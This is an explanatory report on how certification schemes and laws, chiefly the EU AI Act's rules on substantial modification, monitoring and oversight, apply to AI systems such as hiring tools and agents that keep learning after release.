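*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) warns that certification does not automatically mean compliance with the EU's AI Act. A certificate also may not cover the product a customer wants to buy, so the customer should check its scope.

ISO/IEC 42005 is a separate ISO standard on assessing how an individual AI system affects people and society. According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), it is guidance for organisations' internal use, and nobody can be certified to it.

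### Which evidence survives a change in the system?

Evidence about processes shows what people in an organisation do, such as testing updates and recording complaints. Evidence about behaviour shows what the AI system does, such as how often it rejects qualified women. Most of the schemes above produce evidence about processes. The difference matters much more after a learning system has changed than it does when a company tests a frozen system, where it matters little because the company can collect both kinds of evidence at once.

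Suppose CodeBot's provider publishes a Hiroshima report in March, receives an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and pays an outside laboratory to test how often the coding assistant writes insecure code. By June, CodeBot has updated its weights hundreds of times.

The laboratory's result was the best evidence of how CodeBot behaved in March, but it is now the most out of date. It may still be roughly right in June, but nobody can know that without retesting CodeBot or having a good reason to think the updates didn't affect security.

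The certificate is less out of date. If the provider has a rule that no update goes out until it passes a security test, that rule covers June's versions as well as March's, and an auditor can check whether staff still follow it without examining every version. However, the provider could change CodeBot's learning method so much that the test no longer catches the important mistakes, which would make the rule much less useful even if staff still followed it.

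The Hiroshima report may be the least out of date, but that is because it contains little information about CodeBot. A statement such as "we red-team our models before release" can remain true through any number of updates. If the provider had included the laboratory's error rate, the report would have been more useful in March but out of date sooner. Bogen and colleagues reasonably ask companies for more specific disclosures, but when a system keeps learning, those disclosures also need to be more frequent.

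### Can sound processes produce a harmful system?

The case for certifying processes is strongest when a system changes too often for outsiders to test each version. An outside laboratory can't visit CodeBot's provider every five hours, but the provider can run automatic tests that often, and an auditor can check that it does. Unlike a finished test report, a good process can also respond to problems that nobody expected at release. If users report a new kind of mistake, staff can add it to the tests for all later versions.

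Organisations may also find a management system easier to maintain than a series of separate assessments. *TVS Sidekick* (2025) describes how TVS SCS UK, a supply-chain company, introduced ISO/IEC 42001 while deploying an AI assistant. The company built on its existing management systems, particularly for information security, and included AI in its periodic risk assessments. Keeping up with current risks was one of the main challenges. Because this is one company's account of its own work, it shows that the approach is workable but does not establish that it made the assistant safer.

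The objection is that an organisation can follow every procedure and still release a harmful system. The hiring company might test every weekly version for bias against women and never notice that the tool has learned to reject people with gaps in their employment, many of whom took time off to care for children or recover from illness. Its records would be complete, and the auditors would have no obvious reason to fail it. The company would also have chosen the test and the pass mark itself, perhaps based on how many updates it wanted to release.

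Defenders of certification can fairly answer that a competent auditor would question such a narrow test, and that the standard requires the company to keep improving its methods. But this relies on the auditor understanding the product well enough to see what is missing, and on somebody detecting the harm, which takes evidence about behaviour.

There is too little evidence so far to settle whether certification to ISO/IEC 42001 helps. *LAAF* (2026) describes the evidence on the standard's adoption as thin, because accredited certification began only in 2024–2025. That leaves little basis for comparing the systems of certified and uncertified organisations. *CEDAR-42001* tries out its method on the October 2023 accident in which a driverless Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. The standard came out two months later, so the case can't show whether certification would have helped.

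A better approach is to keep both kinds of evidence and not substitute one for the other. In the *CEDAR-42001* method, an assessor leaves the auditor's finding on a requirement unchanged and separately judges what conclusions the evidence supports about the system itself. A provider could then meet the requirement to have a security test but get a poor mark for what the test covers. The draft of ISO/IEC 42006 also allowed a management-system certificate to be part of a wider product certification scheme that includes an examination of the product.

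An assessor could examine the system itself using the AI Assessment Catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* contrasts this catalogue with ISO/IEC 42001. The catalogue works like a long questionnaire, covering one system's technical characteristics and operation step by step. The result is closer to what a job applicant or a patient would care about, but the assessor would have to revisit it as the system learned.

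Auditors can also learn more from a process audit by asking what the process has done. At the yearly surveillance visit, the hiring company's auditors could ask how many of the past 52 weekly updates failed the bias test and what happened to them. If several failed and the company held them back, the procedure is having some effect. If none failed, the tool may be very reliable or the test may be too easy, and the auditors would have to examine the tool's decisions to find out which.

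## What does the law require of systems that keep learning?

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to keep them accurate, monitored and open to human control for as long as people use them. One provision covers systems that keep learning after release. The Act seldom specifies how often a system must be checked, but it makes providers commit to their own figures and test schedules, which gives auditors more to check against than the international principles do. Most of these duties start in December 2027 at the earliest, because the EU postponed them in July 2026. South Korea already has a comparable law, although its government is mostly holding off on fines. Colorado's law on automated decisions takes effect in January 2027.

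### Which systems count as high-risk

The Act's definition of an AI system is close to the OECD's and includes systems that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". A provider's duties depend mainly on what the system is for. A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device, or a safety component of one. It can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which includes hiring, education and biometrics.

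Suppose a logistics company uses the hiring tool that retrains every week on recruiters' decisions. The tool scores CVs, and the company's recruiters read the highest-scoring ones and decide whom to interview. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, the provider could not avoid the high-risk class by arguing that the tool only gives advice. According to the legal blog Data Protection Report (2026), the draft keeps a system in that class even when people take part in the decision, because their involvement can't change what the system is for. The draft's examples of high-risk systems include tools that rank candidates or score their answers. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*, a law firm's summary, adds that complying with the high-risk rules still requires human involvement.

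The exemptions are narrow. One covers systems that perform a limited procedural task. A CV parser, which copies details from a CV into a standard form, may qualify if its provider documents why and registers it. A parser that gradually learned to rank candidates by how likely they are to be hired would be hard to classify, because classification depends on the purpose the provider states, and the provider would still be selling it as a parser.

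The guidelines carry limited weight. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) describes them as non-binding and leaves authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice. The guidelines were still a draft in mid-August, when Kowalski (2026), a lawyer at DAC Beachcroft, advised companies to study them.

### What the provider must test and disclose

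The provider must carry out a conformity assessment before selling the hiring tool. Among the Annex III uses, only biometrics currently involves outside assessment bodies, according to the explanatory notes in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July. The provider therefore does the assessment itself.

Article 9 requires the provider to test the tool before release against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider chooses beforehand. The provider might require, for example, that a man and a woman with equal qualifications score within two points of each other in 95% of test pairs. Article 11 requires the provider to document how the tool complies and to keep the documents up to date. An auditor can then repeat the test in December and see whether the retrained tool still passes.

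Article 9 makes testing compulsory only before release, but it describes risk management as a "continuous iterative process" over the system's whole life and requires the provider to take into account what it learns from monitoring. Article 17 requires the provider to document its test procedures, including those for after development, and how often it will carry them out. A provider that retrains its tool every week but tests it once a year would have to record that schedule, and a regulator could ask how it amounts to a continuous process.

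Article 13 requires the tool's instructions for use to give its purpose, the accuracy the employer can expect and the circumstances that could affect that accuracy. Where appropriate, they must also describe how well the tool works for particular groups of people. They must disclose any changes to the tool and its performance that the provider had "pre-determined" when it first assessed conformity. The logistics company should therefore learn from the instructions that the tool retrains every Monday on recruiters' decisions and how the provider expects its accuracy to change.

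This duty covers planned changes and doesn't require the provider to send a notice after each update. The instructions won't mention unplanned changes. But they must also be "correct", and a provider that declared 90% accuracy in March would struggle to defend that figure if accuracy had fallen to 80% by December. The rules on substantial modification determine whether announcing a change also exempts the provider from a new assessment.

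### What overseers must be able to do

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively throughout the period of use. The provider can build controls into the tool, specify measures for the employer to take, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing the tool must be able to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies and unexpected performance;
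- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse an output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely, for example with a stop button.

Weekly retraining has little effect on a recruiter's ability to disregard a score, but it makes the tool's limits harder to understand, because they may have changed since the recruiter learned about them. Article 14 doesn't mention briefing overseers again after a change, but a provider that never told them about the new limits could hardly claim to have enabled them to understand those limits.

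A stop button halts the system but doesn't correct what it has learned, which is mainly the provider's job. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system doesn't comply must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it.

### Feedback loops

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level, and to perform consistently in these respects "throughout their lifecycle". A tool is unlikely to breach this rule by becoming more accurate, but it might if it loses the ability to assess warehouse managers while it learns about drivers.

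Article 15(4) requires providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. They must also address any such feedback loops with "appropriate mitigation measures".

The hiring tool could produce such a loop. Suppose it slightly underrates people with gaps in their employment. Recruiters read only the top 20 of every 100 CVs, so they see few of these applicants and invite even fewer. On Monday the tool retrains on the invitations, which seem to confirm that recruiters don't want people with gaps, and it scores such applicants lower. After a few months, hardly any of them reach the top 20, although no recruiter decided to exclude them.

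The provider could weaken the loop by having recruiters read a random sample of CVs without seeing the scores, then including those decisions in the training data. The Act leaves the choice of method to the provider. Article 10 also requires providers to examine their data for bias, especially where outputs influence later inputs. Providers could already use sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias in high-risk systems when strictly necessary. Article 4a, added in July 2026, lets deployers do the same under the same safeguards.

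Article 15(4)'s rule on feedback loops covers only some of the ways learning can go wrong. Even without a feedback loop, the tool can pick up recruiters' prejudices from one week of their decisions, or forget what it learned earlier. The general duties on bias and consistent accuracy have to cover these cases.

The Act also doesn't define "continue to learn". A hiring tool could have frozen weights but store notes about which candidates recruiters prefer. It would make sense for the term to cover such a tool, because its biased scores can influence recruiters' choices, which then enter the notes and affect later scores.

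### Monitoring after release

The main duty after release is post-market monitoring under Article 72. Providers must actively and systematically collect, document and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime to evaluate its "continuous compliance". Deployers may supply some of this data. Recital 155, one of the Act's explanatory notes, calls monitoring key to dealing promptly with risks from systems that continue to "learn" (AI Act Explorer).

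The provider of the hiring tool therefore can't rely on its March assessment alone. It needs a written monitoring plan and enough data to judge whether the tool still complies. It must report any serious incident it finds to the authorities, normally within 15 days. Serious incidents include breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination by the tool would probably count.

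Article 72 doesn't say how often the provider has to analyse the data. Monitoring must be proportionate to the technology and its risks, so a regulator could reasonably argue that a tool that changes every week needs more frequent checks than one that doesn't change. The Commission was supposed to set out a binding template for monitoring plans by 2 February 2026. Under the July amendments, it will instead issue guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. The European Union said this would give providers more flexibility to fit monitoring to their own organisations. That may work well for careful providers, but the binding template would have been an obvious place to set a minimum frequency for systems that keep learning.

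### What the employer must do

Under Article 26, the logistics company must use the tool according to the provider's instructions. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Before using the tool at the workplace, it must inform workers' representatives and any affected workers.

The company must also monitor the tool "on the basis of the instructions for use". Recruiters may not notice a gradual change if the instructions only advise them to watch for errors, so it helps if the instructions include a definite check, such as comparing the share of older applicants in the top 20 with last month's share. When the company has reason to think the tool poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the tool and tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay.

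Employers also influence what such a tool learns. Article 26 requires them to ensure that the input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative. The Act defines input data as the data a system uses to produce an output. A CV clearly qualifies, but it is less clear whether a recruiter's later decision to reject the candidate does, even though the tool will train on it.

Article 27 also requires a fundamental rights impact assessment, mainly from public bodies and private organisations that provide public services. The logistics company normally wouldn't have to do one, but a public hospital that used the tool to hire nurses would have to do one before first use and update it if the hospital considered any part out of date.

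Under Article 25, an employer can also take on the provider's duties by selling the tool under its own name, substantially modifying it, or using a general-purpose chatbot for a high-risk purpose. Data Protection Report warns that companies may put a chatbot to high-risk use by accident, for example by building an agent to sift CVs. The July amendments specify what the original provider must give the new one, including technical documentation, known failure modes and access for testing. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that its system is not to be turned into a high-risk one.

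### What the applicant receives

Article 26 requires the logistics company to tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. If the company rejects someone on the basis of the system's output, Article 86 may entitle that person to an explanation. This right applies only if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect and the applicant considers that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

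The explanation must be "clear and meaningful" and cover the tool's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The company might explain that the tool scored the CV 41 out of 100, that recruiters read only CVs scoring above 60, and that the missing forklift licence lowered the score. Article 86 sets no deadline for replying. It also doesn't expressly require the company to mention that the tool has since changed, or that the same CV might score 65 today. Because the tool has changed, a good explanation depends on records of the earlier version, as it does under the OECD's principles.

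An applicant who suspects a breach can complain to the national authority that supervises compliance with the Act. Article 86 gives a right to an explanation but not to a new decision. EU data protection law separately gives people a right to human intervention in some fully automated decisions.

### What changed in July 2026

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows no changes to the wording of Articles 13, 14, 15, 26 and 86. The biggest change was a delay to the timetable. The European Union said that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and that starting on time would have raised companies' costs without good reason.

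| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amendments enter into force |
| 2 August 2026 | The Act's general start date, which the EU kept |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's guidance on monitoring plans |
| 2 December 2027 | Articles 6–27 start to apply to the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | The same articles start to apply to AI in regulated products |
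| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Articles 72 and 86 are in a different chapter, which the EU did not postpone. *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), a guide by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, notes that the general start date still stands and that only certain obligations moved. Formally, the duty to monitor (Article 72) and the right to an explanation (Article 86) have therefore applied since August 2026. But both depend on a system being high-risk, and the classification rules don't apply to hiring tools until December 2027, so a rejected applicant probably could not rely on Article 86 before then.

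The EU also weakened the AI literacy duty in Article 4. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff were sufficiently AI-literate, but now they must take measures to support that literacy, without having to guarantee any particular level. The change matters for systems that keep learning because staff knowledge can go out of date. The duty to choose competent and trained overseers for high-risk systems did not change, so the logistics company will still have to train the recruiters who oversee its tool.

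The Commission can limit the duties in Articles 9–15 for some regulated products where other EU product law offers at least equal protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify the cases.

The rules are looser for systems already on the market. Under Article 111, a high-risk system released before the rules for it start to apply comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception. The provider can keep selling the same model to new customers, so a company that first sold its hiring tool in November 2027 might let it retrain for years without having to meet the duties on accuracy, oversight or feedback loops.

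Whether it could do so depends on what counts as a change in design. The company could argue that weekly retraining is the design and that only the weights have changed. A regulator could answer that a tool with a different way of ranking people is no longer the one that was on the market in 2027. Recital 177 of the original Act equates a significant change with a substantial modification. But a substantial modification is judged against what the provider planned in its first conformity assessment, and an older system may never have had one. The question needs an answer before December 2027, because the current wording gives companies a reason to release learning systems early.

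### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. The International Trade Administration, a US government agency, reports that the Korean government is deferring most investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious harm, such as deaths or human rights violations.

The strictest duties apply to "high-impact AI", roughly the equivalent of the EU's high-risk category. According to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), operators must provide a way for people to supervise these systems and intervene in them. They must also give a meaningful explanation of the system's results, the main criteria behind them and a summary of the training data. Chambers' *Fintech 2026* (2026), a legal guide, adds that they must post key details on their websites and keep records for five years.

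If a hiring tool retrained every week, the website details would be difficult to keep accurate because its criteria and training data would keep changing. Operators also have to run a risk management plan, which could cover changes after release. But as Cooley explains, operators must make efforts to assess effects on fundamental rights before they build the AI into a product or service, so this impact assessment would describe the hiring tool before it had learned anything from its users.

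### Colorado's law on automated decisions

Colorado's SB 26-189 replaces a broader 2024 law that never took effect, and it starts on 1 January 2027, the same day as California's new rules on automated decisions (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026). A lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the Colorado law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

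Colorado's attorney general was still drafting the detailed rules in October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) complained on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that companies would have little time to prepare. The attorney general has promised to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw pointed out that this promise isn't binding.

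The law applies when an automated tool "materially influences" an important decision about someone, such as one about a job, a home or a loan. According to a Taiwanese news report, *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉安庭, 2026), this means having a more than trivial effect on the decision, which can include ranking or scoring people. A tool that decides which CVs recruiters read would probably qualify, even though a person makes the final choice.

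Developers must tell deployers about a tool's intended uses, known limitations and types of training data. An employer must notify applicants before using the tool. After an unfavourable decision, it has 30 days to explain the decision and the tool's role in plain language. It must also tell the applicant how to request "meaningful human review". These duties go further than the EU's Article 86, which sets no deadline and doesn't provide for a review. However, EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, notes in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that human review is available only in some cases and that many industries are exempt. Only the attorney general can enforce the law.

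Colorado's law does less to regulate a tool after release. According to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), legislators removed the 2024 law's requirement to carry out impact assessments. This took away an obvious occasion for an employer to re-examine a tool that had changed. Human review may still reveal a problem with a retrained tool, but only if applicants request it and the reviewer looks beyond the individual case.

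Applicants will also be able to correct inaccurate personal data that the employer used in a decision. If the hiring tool had already retrained on a CV that wrongly showed a two-year gap, correcting the file would help that applicant, but it wouldn't remove what the tool had learned from the mistake.

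## When does learning turn an approved system into a new one?

Under the EU's AI Act, learning turns a high-risk system into a new one when it causes changes that the provider didn't plan for and that affect the system's compliance or purpose. The provider must then carry out a new conformity assessment. Changes that the provider determined, assessed and documented in advance don't require one. It is unclear how exact that advance description has to be, or whether many small updates can add up to a large one. The Commission must issue guidelines on this but doesn't appear to have published even a draft as of late November 2026.

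### The test, step by step

Article 3(23) defines a *substantial modification* as a change after release that is "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or modifies the assessed purpose. Consider the hiring tool that retrains every week on recruiters' decisions. To find out whether this month's version is still the system it assessed, the provider would go through these steps:

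1. It establishes what has changed since release. The definition covers any change to the system, so new weights, stored notes, settings and replacement components all qualify.
2. It checks whether the first conformity assessment foresaw or planned the change. If so, the change is not a substantial modification and the test ends here.
3. If not, it checks whether the change affects compliance with the high-risk requirements, such as those on accuracy, bias and human oversight.
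4. It also checks whether the intended purpose has changed, for example from ranking applicants to ranking employees for promotion.
5. If the answer to step 3 or step 4 is yes, the tool counts as a new system. The provider must assess it again, even if the only customer is one that already uses it.

Under Article 43(4), changes to a high-risk system that continues to learn, and to its performance, do not count as a substantial modification if the provider pre-determined them at the first assessment and included them in the technical documentation. Annex IV requires the documentation to describe these changes in detail, along with the technical measures that will keep the system compliant. Writing that "the tool improves with use" would not be enough. A better entry would give the retraining schedule, the data source, the tests each version must pass and what happens to a version that fails.

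The Act's explanatory note on this rule, reproduced on the European Commission's *Recital 128* page, adds that the provider must have *assessed* the changes at that point. Under Article 3(23) alone, a provider could argue that it had foreseen the tool would drift, even if it had never checked whether the drift would do harm. The recital also describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which seems to include tools that learn only through stored notes.

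The provider can't pre-determine the weights, because they depend on decisions recruiters haven't made yet, but it can decide in advance how the tool updates and how far its performance may move. Suppose the provider keeps its rule that equally qualified men and women must score nearly the same in 95% of test pairs, and the first version meets this standard in 99% of them. A retrained version that meets it in 96% treats men and women less equally than the original but is still within the limit. If a retrained version meets it in only 93%, the exemption no longer applies. A new assessment wouldn't help much, because the tool would fail the provider's own test, so the sensible response is to restore an earlier version.

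This is close to the interpretation in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a June 2026 report by Daniel Schnurr for the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE). On that view, a system can keep learning from its users without a new assessment, as long as the provider anticipated and assessed the effects and those effects stay within the limits of the original risk assessment.

### Who decides, and who becomes responsible

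The provider of a hiring tool carries out the first assessment itself, so it also makes the first judgement on whether a later change is substantial. A national authority can disagree, but only if it finds out about the change. For many medical devices, however, an outside organisation called a notified body takes part in the assessment.

Under Article 25, a deployer that makes a substantial modification takes on the provider's duties. A shop chain that alters a hiring tool could therefore have to produce technical documentation and a conformity assessment for software it didn't build. The original provider normally has to help, but CERRE finds no direct duty on the shop chain to tell the provider about the change.

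Responsibility is less clear when ordinary use changes the tool. Recruiters' decisions might gradually teach it to mark down older applicants, but the provider designed it to learn from those decisions. Article 25 refers to a company that *makes* a substantial modification, which fits deliberate reconfiguration better than everyday use. The natural reading is that the provider remains responsible for learning it designed, at least while the employer follows the instructions.

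### A test borrowed from product safety

EU product law used this kind of test before the AI Act existed. The Commission's Blue Guide, a 2022 handbook on product rules, treats a modified product as new if it meets three conditions: its original performance, purpose or type has changed in a way that the first risk assessment didn't foresee; the nature of the hazard has changed or the risk has increased; and someone supplies the product or puts it into service. For example, a metal press counts as a new machine if a factory doubles its speed and the safety guard can no longer close in time, but fitting an identical new motor is maintenance.

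The Blue Guide is not binding, but the EU's Machinery Regulation puts a similar definition into law from January 2027. The Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products, has almost the same two-part test as the AI Act. According to CERRE, under the Commission's draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, applying the test to a software update means checking whether the update opens new ways to attack the product or makes known risks more likely or more serious.

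When a changed product needs a new assessment, the Blue Guide doesn't require the manufacturer to repeat tests or rewrite documents on aspects that the change didn't affect. For example, a provider that retrains its hiring tool might need new evidence on accuracy and bias but could keep its evidence on the stop button.

The comparison with machinery works less well when nobody decides on the change. Someone who speeds up a press can consider the safety rules first, but a learning tool can change enough to count as a new system during ordinary use, and the provider will notice only if it is measuring the right thing.

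### Three changes to a hiring tool

CERRE works through variants of an example in which a retailer buys a tool to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. In the variant that is easiest to classify, the retailer also starts using the tool to judge employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings of candidates. Together, these changes are probably a substantial modification unless the first assessment anticipated them all.

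In one of them, the human resources (HR) department regularly retrains the tool on the latest twelve months of applications, and the tool's performance shifts slightly between demographic groups. The retraining is exempt if the provider's assessment included it and the results stay within the assessed limits. Using the same kind of data as before doesn't make it exempt. The retailer can't rely on its own retraining plan, because the exemption covers only changes the provider pre-determined.

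If the provider never planned for customers to retrain the tool, the outcome depends on whether a slight shift "affects" compliance with the rules on bias and accuracy, and the Act gives no figure for how large a shift must be. Retraining started by staff may not count as the automatic adaptation described in recital 128, but this matters less because Article 3(23) excludes every planned change, automatic or not, from the definition of substantial modification.

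The HR department can also alter the tool without retraining it, for example by using the provider's settings to change how much each criterion counts towards the score and lower the cut-off for the shortlist. This changes the ranking but not the code or the training data, and the definition is broad enough to include it. It is unclear whether a provider that supplies a setting has foreseen every way of using it. Suppose the provider tested the tool with work experience counting for between 20% and 40% of the score, but the settings allow up to 90%. The tested range should count, because the definition refers to the assessment, not to what the settings allow. A careful provider would block the values it hasn't tested.

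The lower cut-off sends more CVs to recruiters, which could reduce the harm done by a bad score. The Blue Guide's test is whether a change creates a new kind of hazard or increases the risk, whereas Article 3(23) covers any unplanned change that affects compliance, and its wording isn't limited to changes for the worse. Read literally, the Article could require a new assessment even for an unplanned improvement.

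In the last of these variants, the provider replaces the general-purpose model underneath the tool with a newer version, which significantly affects the tool's accuracy. The provider made the change, so it remains responsible. Accuracy is one of the high-risk requirements, so an unplanned swap looks like a substantial modification. The exemption for learning is a poor fit, because the new model isn't something the tool learned in use. The provider would have to show that it had planned the swap, and it is unclear whether anyone can plan for a model that doesn't exist yet. A commitment to adopt only models that pass a fixed set of tests might be enough, but a regulator might want to know which model. (Separate guidelines cover when a modified general-purpose model itself counts as new, and use a threshold of one-third of the original training compute.)

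Providers often test an update on randomly chosen users before releasing it to everyone. CERRE points out that such a trial, inside a service already on the market, could count either as developing a new version or as putting a modified system into use. If it counts as the latter, the provider of a high-risk system may need a new assessment before the trial. The Act has a separate route for testing high-risk systems in real-world conditions, but it requires a test plan, registration and the participants' informed consent, which is a lot of work for a tool that is updated every week.

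The retailer could also keep the tool unchanged but use it for every job it advertises. CERRE would generally presume that a move from one high-risk use on the Act's list to another is substantial, but it considers expansion within a single use ambiguous. A tool assessed for ranking applicants for cashier jobs might do badly at ranking applicants for accounting jobs, even though both uses are recruitment.

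### An approved update that upsets other systems

The same report describes a hospital where four AI systems from different companies depend on one another. A risk model estimates each patient's chance of dying or having major complications within 30 days of an operation. An anaesthesia advice system uses that estimate to suggest doses. After the operation, a ward monitor uses it to set alarm limits, which are tighter for high-risk patients and looser for low-risk patients so that staff aren't overwhelmed by alarms. A bed-management system uses the monitor's results.

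The provider of the risk model recalibrates it on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The provider declared this update in advance in a change-control plan, which US medical regulators also use. Judged on its own, the update is probably not a substantial modification.

But suppose the old version would have rated a 78-year-old man as high-risk and the new one rates him as medium-risk. The new rating may well be more accurate. However, the ward monitor's provider set the alarm limits using the old ratings, so the monitor may now wait longer to alert a nurse, making it less safe for him even though nobody changed it.

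The Act settles some of this. The risk model's provider can rely on its plan, and Article 72 requires providers to include interaction with other AI systems in their monitoring where relevant. The ward monitor's provider therefore can't ignore late alarms on the grounds that another provider's system caused them. But it is doubtful that new input from another product is "a change to an AI system", and nobody carried out a conformity assessment of the four systems together, so there is no baseline for the combination.

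It is just as unclear who is responsible. Article 25 requires a provider of a high-risk system to have written agreements with the suppliers of its components, but here the hospital connected four separate products, and the companies may not count as one another's suppliers. According to CERRE, the Act largely does not specify how companies should notify each other of modifications. The hospital knows which systems it has connected, so it may be best placed to insist on a warning before each update and to retest the whole chain. If the risk model learned continually, the hospital would have to do this repeatedly.

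### How broadly to draw the first assessment

Providers have a reason to plan the scope of the first conformity assessment strategically, because so much depends on it. A provider could assess its hiring tool only for entry-level shop jobs, with one set of scoring weights and no retraining. That would be cheap to test, but a customer who wanted to go beyond that scope might have to pay for a new assessment or become the provider itself. The provider could instead assess the tool for all retail jobs, a wide range of settings and weekly retraining, and most later changes would then be planned changes. CERRE observes that this choice determines, before anyone has modified the system, who bears the burden of reassessment.

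A broad assessment risks approving behaviour nobody has seen. A provider might test five versions of its tool and use the results to cover the next 500. No outside body reviews the first assessment of a hiring tool, so a provider could be tempted to describe future changes broadly and test few of them.

The Act's wording limits how broadly a provider can define permitted changes. A plan to "adapt to customers' needs" specifies no changes in advance, so a regulator could reject it under Article 43(4). A wider range of permitted changes also needs more supporting evidence. The provider could retrain its tool week by week on two years of old hiring decisions and track how it changes. This would provide evidence about how the tool learns, not just about one version. The test could still miss some problems, because old decisions can't reproduce the feedback loop between the tool's scores and recruiters'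 invitations.

A broad plan is easier to defend if every new version has to pass the same strict tests before anyone uses it, because those tests should keep a bad version from reaching the employer.

Small updates can also add up to a large change. If each weekly version widens the gap between men's and women's average scores by 0.1 points, no single update looks important, but after a year the gap has grown by 5.2 points. Article 3(23) refers to the *initial* assessment, which suggests comparing December's version with the one assessed in March, not with last week's. But it also refers to "a change", singular, so a provider could argue for judging each update separately.

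CERRE suggests that someone could periodically check whether a series of small updates has become a substantial modification. It would weigh this check against the extra work involved, and it generally wants routine updates to stay outside the rules so that companies aren't afraid to improve their products. That concern is reasonable, though Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the members that gave support or input to the series of reports. The check would add little work for a provider that already tests each version, because it would only have to keep the original results and compare the new ones with them.

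### Can an agent with untraceable drift comply?

Agents are harder to keep within limits set in advance because they plan their own steps and act through other software. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that high-risk agents with "untraceable behavioral drift" can't currently satisfy the Act's essential requirements. They count accumulated memory as adaptiveness, so their argument can also apply to agents whose weights are frozen.

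The legal test supports them, because a provider that wants to use the exemption has to show that a change stayed within what it assessed. For example, a recruitment agent might screen CVs and write notes to itself about what worked. If the provider keeps dated copies, it can find the note from 3 May in which the agent recorded a preference for graduates of two universities, and then test how the note affected the agent's rankings. If the agent overwrites its notes and nobody keeps copies, the provider may know only that the agent now behaves differently, and would struggle to show that it had planned for the change. Article 12 also requires high-risk systems to be able to log events that help identify a possible substantial modification, which would be hard to do for a change that leaves no record.

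Nannini and colleagues' conclusion applies only to agents in high-risk uses whose drift is untraceable. They do not argue that every learning agent is illegal. The word "currently" also ties the conclusion to April 2026, when they wrote. Most of the technical standards were then still working drafts, and the EU's AI Office had published no guidance on agents or on behaviour that changes during use.

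The more permissive reading, that learning within assessed limits is lawful, is compatible with this as long as the provider can show that the system stayed within those limits. It is less clear how much the provider has to trace. If it had to explain why each weight changed, hardly any neural network would qualify and the exemption for learning would be almost useless, which legislators presumably didn't intend. More plausibly, the provider has to keep a record of each version and show through tests that each one stayed within the limits.

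A hiring tool that only scores CVs could meet that standard, because testers can run the same CVs through every version. An agent with access to email, a calendar and the web can do far more than any fixed set of tests covers, so the pessimistic view seems more accurate for such agents.

General-purpose assistants often have no initial conformity assessment to compare later changes with. HR staff might first ask the company's assistant to summarise CVs and later to compare candidates, moving it towards high-risk use without anyone deciding to do so. CERRE notes that Article 25's rule on repurposing such a system for high-risk use is not well suited to agents whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour.

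### The guidelines are still missing

The Commission is legally required to write guidelines on substantial modification, but has no deadline for them. The amended text of *Article 96* sets a deadline of 1 August 2027 for separate guidelines on how the AI Act fits with other product laws. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists the modification guidelines among the Commission's planned documents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), dated 24 November, reports a draft template for fundamental rights impact assessments but no draft on modification.

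The Commission has already been late with its guidelines on classifying high-risk systems, which were due in February 2026. *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* (Duball, 2026) reports that the draft came out on 19 May. Technical standards could fill part of the gap, because the Act presumes that a system conforming to a harmonised standard meets the requirements that standard covers. But *AI Act* (European Parliament Research, 2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that only one such standard had appeared by then, on quality management.

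CERRE recommends that the guidelines combine general criteria with lists of changes that do and don't count, and add numerical thresholds where feasible. EU guidance on medical-device software already includes a flowchart and examples of both kinds of change. For systems that keep learning, a sample Annex IV entry would be particularly useful because it would show how precisely a provider has to describe future changes. A company that wants to launch a hiring tool that keeps learning in December 2027, when the high-risk duties start to apply, has to write its own entry before then, even if the Commission hasn't published a sample.

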